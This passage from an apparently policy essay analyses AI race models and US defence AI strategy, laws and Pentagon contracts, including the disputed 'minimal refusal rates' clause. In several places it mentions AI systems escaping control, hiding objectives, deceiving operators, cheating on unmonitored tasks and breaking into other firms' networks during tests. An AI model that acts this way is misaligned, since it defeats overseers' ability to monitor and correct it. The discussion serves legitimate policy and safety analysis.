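| Situation | Lead over closest rival | Rival's enmity | Leader's safety effort | Chance of disaster |
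|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two domestic firms compete | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The firms merge and nothing else changes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The merger also raises foreign enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| The foreign rival then catches up somewhat | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The merger doubles safety effort if the foreign rival doesn't react. If the rival comes to see the merged project as a mortal threat, most of that gain disappears. If it also responds by speeding up, safety effort falls below its pre-merger level.

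Whether state control helps therefore depends on whether it changes the lead or the hostility more. Once the domestic race is over, doubling both leaves safety effort the same. In this example, greater hostility alone can't make the merger harmful, because a lead of 0.3 still allows a safety effort of 0.3 at maximum hostility. The merger is harmful only if the lead also falls below 0.25.

A merger also helps less if the domestic firms weren't close beforehand. If they had been 0.3 apart, the domestic race would have allowed a safety effort of 0.75, but the race with the foreign rival would already have limited it to 0.5. Merging the firms would then change nothing unless it altered the lead or the hostility.

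The model cannot predict how a national project would affect the American lead or China's reaction. Forethought could not tell whether centralising would lengthen the lead, and the claim that a national project would alarm China is a judgement about Chinese officials.

### Luck and secrecy

In the basic model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and make states the players. A state's score determines only its chance of winning, and what they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 62 percent of the time if decisiveness is 5 and more than 99 percent if it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety effort returns to D/e.

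More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting safety slightly. Officials who are sure that extra effort will win the race may therefore take more risks than those who think progress depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the danger.

In their model, when states know each other's capabilities, one that is far behind may give up, but two that are close will cut safety sharply. When each state knows only its own capability, a weak one may take risks in a race it would otherwise have abandoned. In a simulation with enmity set at 0.9, openness was more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness was above about 6, and less dangerous below that. So classifying a government project might reduce risk near the end of a close, predictable race but increase it while researchers are still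 unsure what will work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the second case with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 the US had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This example shows how a mistaken belief about a secret programme can drive a race, but it doesn't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate it.

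Enmity never raises safety effort in their model, whatever the states know. Safety effort also depends on how much each state cares about disasters. If autocracies care less, they will take fewer precautions, and democracies racing against them will respond by cutting their own.

### When falling behind makes a rival reckless

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that when a race unfolds over time, a longer lead does not always make it safer, contrary to what the formula D/e implies. In each period of the paper's model, two states choose whether to deploy a technology or wait and learn more about it. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version improves the state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that reaches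 the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

The lagging state waits if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning. If enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win with some luck, it gambles on deploying early. The leader may then take more risk too, hoping to win before its rival causes a disaster. In these conditions, the danger falls if the lagging state catches up, because it can then deploy a version it understands better.

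For a national project, this means a somewhat longer American lead could make China more reckless, but a lead so long that China gave up would make the race safer. Defenders of centralisation who want a lead long enough for a pause would therefore need to show that their project could extend the lead beyond the range that makes China more reckless.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponent had done in earlier rounds. But they were individuals playing a simplified game, and government decisions involve many more people.

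*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a partial improvement in safety can increase the overall danger, because it may persuade states to use a technology they would otherwise have held back. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is set at 0.3. If each deployment of the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states always deploy it. If the chance is above about 20 percent, there is a stable outcome in which neither state deploys it until one has learned to do so without risk. Alignment research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent could therefore leave the world worse off.

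This is a problem for the CNAS argument that better alignment would let armed forces lift their restrictions on AI. If alignment improved only a little, commanders might lift restrictions that had been preventing accidents. Larger improvements would still reduce the danger, as would small ones when hostility is so high that states would deploy the technology anyway. Stafford and colleagues also assume that states settle on the safest stable outcome, so real states might do worse.

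### Whether states would choose to race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) asks whether rational states would race at all. Like supporters of an American race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), it assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. The paper argues that, if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

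A system able to defeat any army would threaten its own country if it escaped control. It would also probably have to improve very quickly, since otherwise rivals could keep up or attack before the leader gained its advantage. Rapid improvement would leave little time to develop new control methods when the old ones stopped working, and competition would push states to move resources from control research to capability. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it would be both more likely and more harmful if the assumptions used to justify racing were true.

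They also expect a national project to provoke its rivals. Countries that can steal its research can keep up, and those that can't may attack before the project is finished. Theft would shrink the lead in the D/e formula, while an attack would reflect the kind of hostility that e measures.

The alternative is for both states to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These payoffs assume that their table lists the column player's payoff first.) Each state should therefore hold back if it expects its rival to do so, and race otherwise. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

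With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections wouldn't need to be perfect. But that conclusion depends on the payoffs, which are only an example. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race although both would prefer that neither did.

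The disagreement is therefore mostly about how governments would judge a victory that might lead to loss of control. Katzke and Futerman assume that officials understand this danger. Officials who believed AI was powerful but didn't recognise the danger would see something close to a prisoner's dilemma and would race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds this judgement into a model of two states, each of which either pauses or races. Racing carries a fixed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the basic model, a state at maximum enmity considers disaster no worse than a rival's success. The paper's model allows the harm from losing control to be much greater than the benefit of winning safely, so a state may fear catastrophe more than total defeat.

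When that cost is very high, both states pause out of self-interest. When it is low and the states are close, both race. Between these extremes, the states may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In the second case, the leader's pause makes its own development safer, but the laggard's development still puts the world at risk.

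The model can show when a state would stop racing, but not how much alignment work it would do while racing, because the 15 percent risk is fixed. Roussel and colleagues argue, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as costly. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The officials who would order a pause may see the costs differently from voters.

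Fear of catastrophe may also fail to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. One possible reason is that a shared disaster harms everyone, whoever causes it, so restraint may offer a state little protection if it is certain that its rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway.

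### Governments and their own companies

None of these models includes a government that decides whether to take over its own companies and then races against another state. The worked example assumes the merger and leaves out the government's reasons for it and its goals for the merged project.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a model of competition between companies by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This supports merging companies, at least if the merger doesn't provoke a foreign reaction.

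*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI. Disaster becomes more likely as the leader's technology gets further ahead of a safety threshold that rises over time. Firms are more likely to slow down if they are patient, safety research advances quickly, or the danger is high. The effect of patience supports the case for state control if governments are in fact more patient than companies. But even very rapid safety progress doesn't rule out a race, so a government could fund a great deal of alignment research and companies could still develop AI faster than they could make it safe.

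In other models, the government is a regulator. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator sets minimum safety levels for two companies that develop and adapt a technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a model by Naude and Dimitri in which public procurement and taxes on development can encourage companies to cooperate and reduce risk. Of these models, it comes closest to describing the Pentagon's role as a customer. It suggests that procurement could raise safety effort, but the effect would depend on what the government's contracts rewarded.

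### What the models leave out

Most of these race models assume that safety slows a developer down. Some alignment work instead helps a developer compete, because an AI system that reliably follows its user's intentions is more useful. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that safety and competitive advantage sometimes coincide, but they leave this out of their main model.

Suppose the basic formula is changed so that half of the performance a team gives up for safety comes back because the system works better. Each unit of safety then reduces performance by only half a unit, so the leader can choose twice as much safety. In the last row of the worked example, its safety effort would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. This would strengthen the argument that armed forces have a selfish reason to fund alignment, but only for faults that affect performance during the race, not for hidden ones.

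The models also represent safety effort as a single quantity and do not distinguish between containing a system and aligning it. Even a reliable prediction of more safety effort would therefore not imply more alignment research.

The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues also leave out learning from accidents. In both, a disaster ends the race, and no smaller failures reveal a danger and lead people to change their plans. In reality, an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in might make officials take loss of control more seriously, or give engineers a fault to study. It might also make officials take loss of control less seriously, if they concluded that such incidents were manageable.

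*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development stays safe only while a developer's ability to make systems safe keeps ahead of what those systems can do. Even without accidents, racing leaves researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives, so they will know less when they face a dangerous one. A developer in the basic model chooses its safety effort once and pays for it immediately. In practice, even unlimited spending at the last stage may not make up for research that nobody had time to do earlier.

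Finally, models in which the players are states treat each government as one decision-maker with one set of aims. But a defence ministry, a testing centre and a legislature may disagree about how large the lead is and how dangerous it would be to lose it. If the lead is 0.2, defence officials who put enmity at 1 would accept a safety effort of 0.2, while diplomats who put it at 0.5 would accept 0.4. The project's safety would then depend on which of them had the authority to delay it.

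## What defence and AI policy documents say about alignment

The race models treat a government as a single decision-maker, but officials disagree about how much risk to accept. Policy documents show whose view became written policy. They can also help test the claim that public-private partnerships treat advanced AI as a weapon or a force multiplier (something that lets the same forces achieve more).

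### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

In a six-page memorandum dated 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to build an "AI-first" fighting force. He issued two related memoranda the same day and gave a speech on the subject three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (Holland & Knight, 2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors.

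Much of the language is warlike. Hegseth calls military AI an arms race and wants it to make American forces "more lethal and efficient". He set up seven projects to lead this work. Three concern fighting, including Agent Network, which develops software agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. Two concern intelligence. The other two put AI into everyday work, and one of them is GenAI.mil, a platform Hegseth wanted to reach all three million of the department's staff. He also planned to draw on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment through partnerships with AI companies.

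The claim therefore describes this document fairly well, though "force multiplier" fits better than "weapon" because many of the projects speed up planning, analysis and office work. But seeing AI as a force multiplier doesn't imply giving alignment a low priority. CNAS argued that an armed force that wants more from AI needs systems it can trust, so Hegseth could have told his staff to establish that trust before they fielded models widely.

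### What "imperfect alignment" can mean

Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, and the sentence could mean at least three things.

If he meant alignment in the technical sense, he was telling commanders to field systems that might pursue the wrong objectives. If he meant it in the sense of the CDAO's lexicon, which concerns human preferences and values, he was giving a much milder instruction to accept models whose answers some people would dislike. Or he may have meant agreement among offices and policies, as he does later in the memorandum when he orders the CDAO to ensure that existing guidance "aligns with" his directives. The surrounding paragraph somewhat supports this administrative meaning, because it discusses learning speed and adoption rates and never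 mentions how models behave.

The technical meaning of "alignment" is still the most likely. In a strategy about AI models, the "risks" of alignment would normally be risks from the models. Disagreement between offices would cause delay, so it wouldn't be a risk to weigh against delay. CNAS understood the line this way. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) cite the line in *The NDAA*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary, as a sign that Hegseth seemingly valued speed above everything else.

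Whichever meaning is intended, the rest of the memorandum requires nobody to check models for wrong objectives. Hegseth ordered measures of how fast the department deploys AI, how much staff use it and how much it affects their missions. He also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", but no measure of alignment, and he wanted future funding to depend mainly on usage and mission impact. A project leader who spent three months investigating a model's odd behaviour would look worse on those measures than one who deployed it.

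Hegseth wanted operators to try new systems and report back within days so that developers could correct mistakes quickly. This should work well for ordinary unreliability but less well for misalignment, because users may see no fault to report.

### Thirty days, and the barriers to testing

Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange with vendors to get the latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The rule favours vendors that can quickly install and update models on military networks, including classified ones. It also leaves little time for independent testing after release. An official who wants more time would have to argue against one of the department's buying criteria.

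The rule could sometimes improve alignment. Newer models sometimes misbehave less, so an army that keeps old ones for years may also keep their faults. The arrangements for delivering new models quickly can also deliver corrections. Developers also test their models before public release, so the 30 days after it are not the only time for testing. The risk is greater when a new model is worse than the old one in ways its developer missed, or when the department uses it for work that the developer never tested.

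Testing also appears on Hegseth's list of "blockers". He told officials to eliminate obstacles in data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring where these inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. In his speech on 12 January, which the department reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

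Some of these barriers should probably be removed. Two offices may each spend months approving the same software, and dropping one approval wouldn't necessarily reduce safety. But the memorandum doesn't distinguish duplicate paperwork from a test that might reveal deception. In terms of the four measures, it gives officials new authority to remove delays but gives no one new authority to impose them.

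The board has no power over requirements set by Congress. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, is department policy, and the deputy secretary can already waive its review process for urgent military need. But Basumallik and colleagues explain that Congress now requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any such waiver within 30 days and give the reasons. An alignment test that existed only as department policy would have no similar protection.

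The Pentagon revised a targeting doctrine in April 2026 without a public announcement, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian news site Mail.ru. The doctrine covers systems in which AI can start an action while a person monitors it, whereas previously a person started the action. It says the speed of future fighting may require fully autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that its network of AI agents would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

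### "Responsible AI" and any lawful use

For years the Pentagon had used "responsible AI" to mean its policies on safe and ethical use. Hegseth gave the phrase a different meaning under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the CDAO 90 days to make benchmarks for objectivity a primary buying criterion. He also said the department must use models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services, and contracts with several developers now include it.

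This passage mostly concerns whose intentions a model should serve. A developer might train a model to refuse to help select targets, or forbid that use in its contract. Under the new policy, the law and the chain of command would set the limits, not the developer. The order therefore isn't an instruction to accept systems that pursue their own objectives.

Retraining models to remove refusals could still affect alignment indirectly. The objectivity benchmarks might help in one respect, because a model that gives false answers to please its user is poorly aligned with a buyer who wants the truth. But a model can answer political questions accurately and still cheat on unmonitored tasks, and Hegseth did not ask for tests of such cheating.

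### Earlier documents

Defence documents from before 2026 contained more about unintended behaviour. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the closest to alignment. It meant that the department would build systems able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people could disengage or switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. The principle deals with a fault after it appears, and was written for narrower systems than today's general-purpose models.

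The CDAO had staff to support the principles. When it became fully operational in 2022, it had a chief of AI assurance and a Responsible AI division, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*. In August 2025 the department placed the office under its research and engineering chief. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that senior leaders and technical staff had been leaving since the start of the second Trump administration, but it does not report how many of them worked on assurance.

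President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, followed in October 2024. Like later documents, it urged agencies to adopt frontier models, but it gave more space to safeguards than they do. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses, including removing people from decisions on nuclear weapons. Frontier developers could voluntarily submit models for testing to a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

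The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took a very different approach a month later. The first recommendation in its 2024 annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the supplies they needed. It attached no conditions about alignment or control.

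This recommendation is the clearest example of a proposed public-private partnership that treats AI as a strategic weapon. It had no legal force, and Congress did not put such a programme into the 2026 defence authorization act, so it is better evidence of some advisers' views than of government decisions.

*Winning the Race* (2025), the White House's AI Action Plan, is mostly about faster AI development and adoption, including in defence. But it also acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that the resulting unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness.

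CNAS made a similar argument from military self-interest eight months later. But the plan set no budget or deadline for the programme. Hegseth's January memorandum cites the plan twice, for its aims of dominance and international leadership, but doesn't mention the research.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives the subject more attention than Hegseth's strategy did five months earlier. It replaces NSM-25 and applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

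Under assurance, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives it is given. This is nearly the technical meaning of alignment, and much clearer than anything in the January strategy. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system, which is directly relevant to loss of control. Robustness includes performance outside the conditions a system was built for, so the program that ran past the coin would have failed this requirement.

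Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on these four qualities, but set no deadline. He gave officials 120 days, until early October 2026, to propose standard methods for testing AI and to change procurement so that new models arrive quickly. An update of the autonomous-weapons directive was due a month earlier, and it is unclear whether the department met that deadline.

Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying lip service to rights. Two former officials were more favourable in separate essays for the Council on Foreign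 Relations, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together.

On alignment, the text mostly supports the two former officials. It tells agencies to study whether they can direct a model's internal behaviour, and it sets a deadline for testing as short as the one for buying. The critics have a stronger case on independence. Nguyen explains that testing went through a civilian standards body under Biden, whereas Trump's approach brings it inside the national security agencies. Those agencies will know their own needs better than a civilian laboratory would, but they also want to use the models they are testing.

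Trump wants contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a model the government depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a clause could help or hurt, depending on who finds a fault first. It would protect soldiers from losing a system in the middle of an operation. But if a developer discovered that a model already in military use had learned to deceive its operators, the developer would need permission to correct it, and that permission may have to come from the official who most needs the model then.

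Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a temporary waiver. Most observers connected this requirement with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But its literal wording also covers the assurance pillar, so a company that kept supplying models nobody could steer might lose its contracts. If an agency ended a contract for this reason, that would be strong evidence that it was paying attention to alignment.

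### What Congress required

The defence authorization act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth's strategy memorandum. Four of its sections concern how defence and intelligence agencies test or plan for advanced AI, although none uses the word "alignment".

| Section | What it provides | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | The defence secretary may fund AI research institutes, which can build facilities for testing systems before deployment | None |
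| 1533 | A team led by the CDAO writes a standard framework for assessing AI models, and the department uses it on its major systems | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | A committee of senior defence leaders plans for AI more advanced than any existing system, up to AGI | Committee by 1 April 2026, report by 31 January 2027 |
| 6603 | The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer sets standards for testing models in proportion to risk | None |

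*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), reproduced in ETO AGORA's online archive of AI laws, comes closest to addressing loss of control. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The committee must produce a policy for reducing the risks of systems that approach AGI, examine whether people could override AI through technical or other controls, and study what adversaries might do with AGI. Lawfare points out that the law doesn't define AGI, so the committee has some freedom to decide which systems to plan for.

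The law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet three or four times before its report is due. They worry that busy leaders will pass the work to subordinates who can write a report but can't settle hard disagreements. By 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting up the committee, they had found no public sign that it existed. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the department may have set it up without announcing it. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee, with an emphasis on competition with China.

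Section 1533 could eventually do more, because it requires the department to assess the systems it uses. According to ETO AGORA's copy of the section, the assessment framework must set out testing procedures, performance standards and requirements for documenting how models were developed. This documentation could help to expose hidden objectives. The framework must also cover compliance with ethical principles. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* takes these to be the department's own AI principles. If so, Congress has given legal support to a policy that the Barrier Removal Board might otherwise have waived.

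However, Hegseth wants models in use within 30 days of release, while the framework isn't due until 17 months after his memorandum and the assessments are due seven months after that. If the department follows both timetables, it will replace its models several times before it finishes one round of assessments.

The definition of a major system also leaves gaps. It covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used solely for research or testing. If a small cyber unit gave the department's most capable model wide access to networks, that system could still fall outside the definition. Basumallik and colleagues similarly warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

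The other two sections are weaker. Section 6603 covers safety and trustworthiness, but the common uses it names are machine translation and object recognition (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). Agents that plan and act over many steps need different tests. Section 224 leaves the decision to the defence secretary, who could do nothing and still comply. It also allows the money to be spent on many things besides testing, including workforce training and help with software (ETO AGORA's copy of section 224).

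These provisions are still evidence against the idea that government involvement only adds military pressure. They also show that the government was divided. Congress required assessments, partly because outsiders urged it to. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the group helped section 1533 survive the final negotiations. In another section, on the security of AI systems, Congress told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing development against the benefits of reducing risk. Hegseth's memorandum had announced the result of a similar comparison before the department had finished that work.

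### A Chinese position paper

A Chinese document is worded more cautiously than any of the recent American ones. In December 2021 the Chinese government submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. In the paper, China urged major powers to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also called for weapon systems to remain under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time.

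Hegseth's demand for "dominance" contrasts sharply with the Chinese document, but the two had different purposes. The Chinese government was addressing other states and hoped to influence international rules, whereas Hegseth was giving orders to his own staff. A fairer American counterpart is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in 2023. It also calls for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. China's internal orders might resemble Hegseth's more than its diplomacy does, because the People's Liberation Army is interested in using language models for command, but outsiders have little chance to check.

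### From stated policy to actual priorities

Internal orders are better evidence than diplomatic papers because staff can act on them. An officer who wants to hold back a model that seems strange can now cite Trump's requirement that it be steerable, while a superior who wants to deploy it can cite Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment. Trump told agencies to bring their policies into line with his memorandum, so the officer has the stronger case in principle, but the outcome depends on rank, urgency and whether anybody has run a test that could settle the matter.

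Horowitz sees this gap between wording and implementation as the central weakness of the June memorandum. He approves of much of its language on accountability but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Budgets give partial evidence of implementation. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, mainly for uncrewed vehicles and their software. That figure shows how much the department wants to use AI, but it doesn't establish how much the department spends on making AI safe, because alignment research might be in other budget lines.

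Labels are even less reliable. On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and had formed a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts. Stanley said the office's mission was to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The new name covers the same technologies as the old one, although the announcement sounds like a commitment to build a superhuman weapon. The office's programmes continued as before, and The Vanguard USA reports that guidance to the Marine Corps left the rules on responsible use unchanged.

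The Pentagon can value AI for its military usefulness and still restrict it, particularly where its staff already understand what can go wrong. In September 2026 its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, brought in rules for writing software with AI, which her instruction calls "a significant force multiplier". The same instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Pentagon staff have reviewed faulty code for decades, but have much less experience of models that hide their objectives.

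Even policies that nobody carries out can have effects, because rivals read them. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of Trump's memorandum, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), less than three weeks after he signed it. Chinese officials can also read Hegseth's talk of an arms race. If they conclude that the United States will accept imperfect alignment to stay ahead, they may decide that they can't wait for better alignment either.

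## What the Pentagon's contracts asked of AI developers

Contracts are better evidence than strategy memoranda of what the Department of Defense wants from AI developers, because they attach money and duties to particular tasks. In July 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out tasks with many steps.

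The public descriptions of the contracts were vague. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the Pentagon did not say which missions the work would support. The department's notice for OpenAI's award mentioned both "warfighting and enterprise domains", but R&D World reported that OpenAI told the public it would help transform the department's "administrative operations". Albon also noted that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was under scrutiny because an update had led it to produce racist and antisemitic comments. xAI still received its award, although officials may have asked about the problem privately.

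### What the companies agreed to do

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents it obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. According to the article, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". The government blacked out much of the contract text, including the tasks it added later.

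Under the agreements, each company would give the Pentagon access to its best models, brief officials on what future models might do, comment on the department's AI plans and take part in tabletop exercises. Google would also run seminars on "responsible AI". In return, the department could share test data for military tasks and hold briefings on operations and threats, partly to inform what the companies developed and released. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

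This exchange could help or harm alignment. Test data from real missions might show that a model has learned a wrong objective that civilian tests would miss. But developers train models to do well on the tests their customers care about, so if the military tests reward only speed and accuracy, developers will work on those.

An amendment dated 27 February 2026 lets OpenAI place its engineers with the armed forces, including in combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations). The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which could contain one.

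### Risk forecasts from the companies

The task closest to alignment was risk forecasting. All four companies were to predict what dangers their future models might pose and run exercises in which participants imagined possible threats. The reasons given in the contracts are the companies' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and their knowledge of what is coming next. The department wanted to avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the risks.

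Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. She wanted independent assessments instead. She said the companies' forecasts had offered little evidence and had stressed risks that served their interests, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She also questioned whether companies were fit to help design safeguards when their models had recently broken into other firms' networks during tests.

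The case for asking developers is that they know things nobody else does, so an independent assessor who never talked to them would start with much less information. Developers see a model months before outsiders, know how they trained it, and have records of its failures. For example, only the makers of the sleeper-agent models knew about the hidden behaviour.

Khlaaf is right that a company's forecast shouldn't settle the question. A company that wants military business has reason to exaggerate what China might build and to play down faults in its own product. But the break-ins she cites are evidence that models can act against their developers' intentions, so not every warning about loss of control is self-serving speculation. The department could require the companies to hand over the test results behind their forecasts and pay someone else to check them.

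The contract language that The Intercept quotes doesn't require anyone to delay a deployment because a company has predicted a problem, so even a perfect forecast would only give the department information.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The most disputed passage is in an updated OpenAI agreement, labelled P00003. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the deliverables include testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the agreement defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The agreement doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

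It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to this. A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date.

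OpenAI says the department proposed the language in a draft and took it out after OpenAI rejected it. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such a term. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase doesn't appear in any active contract with OpenAI. His statement leaves open whether an earlier version contained it. Another official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.

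The February 27 amendment could have helped to settle the matter. It has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted everything beneath it. (The Intercept has also been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, which readers may want to bear in mind, although the documents came from the government.)

OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the term, so the department evidently wanted it. The evidence doesn't establish that the term reached the final contract, and both parties now deny that it did. OpenAI's denial is consistent with its public statements from months before the documents came out. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) said that OpenAI wasn't providing "guardrails off" models and was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it refused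 a military customer's request about how a model should behave, and the customer accepted the refusal.

### Why fewer refusals need not mean worse alignment

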